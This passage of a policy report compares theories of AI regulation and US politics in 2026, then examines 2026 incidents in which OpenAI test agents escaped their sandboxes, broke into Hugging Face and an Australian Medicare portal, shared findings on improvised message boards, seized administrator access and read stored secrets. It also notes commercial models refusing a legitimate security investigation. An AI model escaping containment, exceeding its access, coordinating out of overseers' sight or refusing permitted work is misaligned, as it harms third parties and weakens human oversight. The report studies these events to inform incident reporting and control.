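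The history of the EU AI Act partly supports his argument. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to rely on codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. France hoped Mistral would compete with the American developers, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Governments with strong commitments to rights evidently became more cautious about regulation once they had companies to protect. But the EU adopted binding rules despite those interests.

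California is also hard to explain in terms of interests. Most leading American AI companies are headquartered there, yet it was the first state to pass a law on frontier AI. Huq could answer that the legislature weakened the bill before passing it. That may explain why the law is mild, but not why the state with the most to lose acted first.

Huq treated digital regulation as secondary to oil and weapons, and suggested that a great power might manage without generative AI. He thought these lower stakes would make it easier for countries to adopt similar rules. But American officials now test frontier models in secret for their hacking ability, and treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Rivalry therefore probably matters more than he thought, and countries are less likely to agree easily.

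Both theories are difficult to refute. Huq complains that Bradford can dismiss any contrary example as an exception to a general tendency. But Huq's theory can also explain nearly everything after the fact, because someone in government or business gains from almost any decision. A fairer test is whether either theory could have predicted what the United States did in 2026.

### American policy before the election

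In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June President Trump set up the voluntary review of new models. Ten days later his administration issued the export order against Anthropic, then withdrew it before the end of the month. By late September the administration had returned to relying on promises, with the White House Accord.

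Bradford could reasonably describe the June order as the exception that American tradition has always allowed for national security, but that does not explain the timing. The same president and party held power throughout, and there is no sign that their beliefs changed in ten days.

Rivalry between states explains why the order targeted foreigners. It also gave the government a reason to end the order, because American organisations were using Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in their own software. But a government worried about falling behind China would not normally want to disable a leading American product. The officials' earlier quarrel with Anthropic may have made them more willing to do so.

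Circumstances explain more of the sequence of events. After a tester reported a way around the model's safeguards, officials used a power they already had. Swedish officials in 2020 were similarly limited to the measures their law provided.

Politicians who share a tradition also disagree about what it requires. Republicans believe in both light regulation and the independence of the states, but these principles conflict over whether states should regulate AI. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the Republican White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In June Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in the Republican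 primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. That month he and 202 other state legislators signed a letter opposing a three-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

### The November elections

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus on AI rules as of mid-September. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments.

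AI probably did not decide the result. Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* (2026) attributes it mainly to anger about the war with Iran and the cost of living. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined two issues, and voters can care about an issue without changing sides because of it. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many of these voters were worried about electricity bills and water, which a frontier safety law would not address.

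The 2026 US midterm campaign weakens the idea that wealthy companies get the policy they pay for. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that technology billionaires and business groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Republican candidates who supported large data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a fund backed by the AI industry, lost its only competitive race on election night, while groups that favour AI safety rules did well. Voters also have material interests, which may count for more when many people can see the effect on their bills.

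The industry had already suffered setbacks over state laws. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, though the figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. On 19 November Representative Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act under which states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. The original bill would have overridden those laws, and the sponsors have not released a revised text. The change came sixteen days after the election, which suggests Democrats felt less need to compromise. Ted Lieu, who is drafting his own bill on AI testing and auditing, has said he would reject federal standards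 that stop states from going further (Broadband Breakfast).

The state laws have also influenced who sits in Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a seat in the House and wants similar rules nationwide. His career is a small example of the pattern Baldwin described, in which a policy adopted for one purpose changes later politics.

### The president's veto

The new Democratic majorities cannot make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The day after the election, Trump said he would probably get along with the Democrats unless they were "destructive", and reminded reporters of his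 veto.

Observers disagree about what will follow. Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could lead him to replace his advisers and because AI companies have become less hostile to regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute expects the veto to block all but a narrow law. It also wants Congress to limit the president's power over AI by requiring the government to persuade a judge before it shuts down a model.

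Rivalries among Democrats could also delay a law that most of the party supports. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming chairs of existing committees are lobbying against one to protect their authority.

### Predictions and tests for 2027

The table applies each explanation to the coming year. Baldwin has not proposed a theory of AI policy, so the last row extends his approach from epidemics to AI.

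| Explanation | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideas (Bradford) | Distrust of technology companies moves Congress towards rights that people can enforce, while Trump defends the older free-market approach | A new law protects national security and investment but gives individuals nothing to enforce |
| Interests and rivalry (Huq) | Congress restricts China's access to chips and models, but adopts only those safety duties that the largest American developers can accept | Congress passes costly duties that the largest developers oppose |
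| Experience (Baldwin's approach) | Policy changes after incidents more than after elections, and officials reuse powers they already have | A serious incident changes little, or a quiet year produces a major law |

The veto makes the final law a poor test of these predictions. Congress might pass a narrow law because companies had influenced it, as Huq would expect, or only because nothing stronger could get past the president. The bill House Democrats pass before they bargain with Trump will be a better test. If they leave out the duties companies most dislike, despite a majority of more than 80 seats, that will support Huq.

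US states offer a clearer test of whether party beliefs or economic interests drive policy. Democrats have newly won six states, where no Republican governor can now veto their bills. If party beliefs matter more, these states should soon pass similar laws. If economic interests matter more, those with the largest AI businesses or data-centre investments should be the most cautious about regulating.

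A serious AI incident would test whether experience influences governments' choices, particularly if those that had opposed regulation then adopted it. The thalidomide disaster helped to pass an American drug bill that had been struggling in Congress. Unlike cholera, however, a frontier model can reach many countries on the same day, so few governments will have time to learn from a neighbour's mistakes first. Baldwin's explanation may therefore work less well for AI.

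Governments responded differently to the hacking incidents of summer 2026. The European Commission sent companies formal requests for information, while the White House negotiated a voluntary agreement. The difference could be due to European beliefs about regulation, the fact that most of the companies were American, or the Commission's enforcement powers, which it had gained only that August. A comparable incident at Mistral, a French company, would help to separate these explanations. If the Commission treated Mistral as strictly as an American company, it would be much harder to argue that Europe regulates because other countries' companies bear the cost.

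## Who can detect a danger and stop it: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 also show how each model works in practice. A rule can prevent harm only if someone notices the danger in time and has the power to act. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control over AI as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. They argue that at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The American government made Anthropic switch off two products in June, but it had no obvious power to halt a test inside a company.

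### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open access to the internet.

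The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. They also used it as a message board, where agents stuck on a task shared what they had found. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They used login details left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws.

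No person directed the attack. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the intrusion continued. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they expected the grading program to check how they had found it. It did not, so the break-in gained them nothing, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

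Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks earlier, on 19 June Australian time. The agent was answering a question about public spending on medicine in an internal test. It failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way round the blocks. It read aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

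### Who knew, and when

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| The victim noticed | Week of 13 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Governments heard | Law enforcement by 16 July; European Commission before 21 July | The agency that runs the portal on 11 September; prime minister's office on 19 September |
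| The public heard | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with software that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its staff then asked leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff ran an open-weight model on their own computers instead, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts.

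Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised some as ones its attacker had taken. OpenAI announced its role a day later. Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

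OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it searched old test records after the Hugging Face attack. It had recorded the breach by 12 August but told nobody in Australia for another 29 days, and said it had spent that time checking the facts. It then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline.

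Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. Officials worried that OpenAI would publish first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to say nothing without mutual agreement. The government therefore also delayed telling the public, though for much less time than OpenAI had.

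### The Hugging Face case under each model

The table applies the main laws and proposals to the July test. Ordinary lawsuits were possible throughout, so the last column shows only what each rule would have added.

| Model and rule | Status in July 2026 | What OpenAI had to do before the test | Who could order a stop | Whom OpenAI had to tell, and how fast | Extra remedy for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
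| Voluntary: White House and Seoul commitments | **Promise** | Write a safety framework | OpenAI | Governments and other developers; no deadline | None |
| Rights-based: negligence law | **Law** | Take reasonable care | A court, usually after the harm | Nobody in particular | Compensation, if it could prove fault |
| Enforced self-regulation: California's SB 53 | **Law** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | OpenAI | The state within 15 days, if the incident counted as critical | None |
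| Command with a voluntary code: EU AI Act | **Law**, but not enforceable until 2 August, and possibly not applicable | Assess risks and secure the model | OpenAI; from August the Commission could restrict a model in the EU | The AI Office, "without undue delay" | None |
| Enforced self-regulation with emergency orders: FRONTIER Act | **Proposed** | Follow a framework and pay for outside checks | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe was imminent | The Commerce Department | None |
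| Command: licence to develop | **Proposed** | Satisfy a regulator about security and risk | The regulator | The regulator, on terms it would set | None |

In practice, only OpenAI could have stopped the test in July. The proposed emergency powers would probably not have changed that, because nobody expected the test to cause harm anywhere near the FRONTIER Act's threshold for an emergency order, and the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover structured tests. Under a licensing system, the regulator could have refused beforehand to allow such a test without a secure sandbox. But OpenAI believed its sandbox was secure, and an inspector might have believed so too.

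Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty probably did not cover the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be covered. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply when a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

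Digital SME, a trade association for small technology firms, points out that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. This makes the case for applying the Act unusually strong. But an unreleased research model did most of the damage. If it had acted alone, the exemption would have been much harder to overcome, although the victim would have suffered almost the same harm.

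Hugging Face's own remedy was also uncertain. Its chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Laws against hacking usually punish people who intend to break in, and nobody intended this break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that Australia's taskforce is considering the same problem, including whether existing law suits AI agents.

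### What regulators could see

Three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that her officials had received incident reports but had no overall picture. She said they had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

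Outside researchers had found two of the cases. Four researchers showed that between 11 May and 2 July OpenAI agents had turned a German wiki for software developers into a message board. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Researchers also reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software repository, and looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the rest.

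It is unclear how much of this OpenAI reported under the AI Act. A Commission spokesman confirmed in early September that the company had filed a report on the wiki, but he would not say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Later that month, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported neither the wiki nor the RubyGems case. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, so a company can interpret the requirement narrowly.

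More staff would help the AI Office check what companies tell it, but those staff could not read the records themselves. Around the end of September, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A regulator would do better to require companies to run such reviews, test how well they work and inspect a sample of the results. American officials can demand documents after an incident, as Alabama's attorney general did by subpoena in August, but only if they know it happened.

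### What the companies missed

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In late May an internal team saw one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to agents in the test but advised that the test did not have to stop. After the overloaded software service failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

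The people leading the July response did not understand the message board's importance, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI's report also says that the guardrails on its public products, which were off for the test, would have detected the attack as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting results by unintended means, which may have taught them to look for such means.

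By 19 July the agents had also entered OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including login details from its security monitoring tool. Agents with enough access might be able to disable such monitoring, which is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on the developer to stop its own models. OpenAI ended the test within about a day of the alert and believed by 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A company ordered to shut down a model at once could have the same trouble finding every copy.

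OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its past tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. This supports requiring developers to share incident reports, since each might otherwise have to discover the same fault separately. The companies deserve credit for looking for these cases and publishing them without being ordered to. But as Digital SME observes, almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack comes from the company responsible. The two companies' first accounts also differed on how the agents had got in.

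### Which failures law could have prevented

The 29-day wait in Australia is the failure a law could most easily have prevented. A fixed deadline would have forced OpenAI to tell Services Australia in August, and a named government contact would have kept the message out of a public inbox. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and accepted that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also supported compulsory reporting. In September, OpenAI had given itself six business days to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, though it decides which incidents are ready.

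A reporting deadline would have done little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. A rule about when to stop a test could have helped much more. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a limit fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A similar rule for AI would halt any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, and allow it to resume only when someone outside the test team agrees. OpenAI had the information to apply such a rule in May, six weeks before the attack. False alarms would delay tests that also help developers find dangerous abilities before release, but a delay of a few days seems acceptable when a model is trying to break out.

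A law could not have shortened the first eight weeks of the Medicare case in the same way, because a deadline starts only when somebody notices a breach, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have become known if his company had not sent the email, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had missed it. Küsters warns that detecting bad behaviour in one agent's reasoning is much easier than raising a timely alarm across millions of runs.

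However, some of the necessary detection tools already existed. Monitoring software can alert staff without blocking the model, so a developer could leave it on during a test and still learn what the model can do. A law or licence could require this now, but it could not require reliable monitoring of models that have learned to hide what they are doing, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

### What incident records would need to show

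Current records are too poor to show whether any of this is improving. In July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that relies on news reports and AI-written summaries. By 28 July 2026 it had at least four entries for the Hugging Face attack, so counting entries would overstate the number of incidents. The entries also differ on how many platforms were attacked. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes a single victim, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four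 other platforms.

The number of known incidents will probably rise even if OpenAI's agents are behaving better, because the company has notified more than 100 organisations and is searching its tests back to November 2025. A rate would therefore be more useful than even an accurate count. Anthropic's first search found about one break-in per 47,000 test records, but that figure includes only what the search could detect, and other developers would have to publish the same figure before anyone could compare them.

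The most informative records would show how long each break-in went undiscovered and who discovered it. If victims and outside researchers keep finding incidents before developers do, reporting deadlines will not be enough, because a company cannot report what it has missed. If developers notice within days but wait weeks to tell anyone, a deadline with real penalties should solve most of the problem. Long gaps between an alert and the decision to stop a test would be the best evidence for giving someone outside the company the power to stop it.
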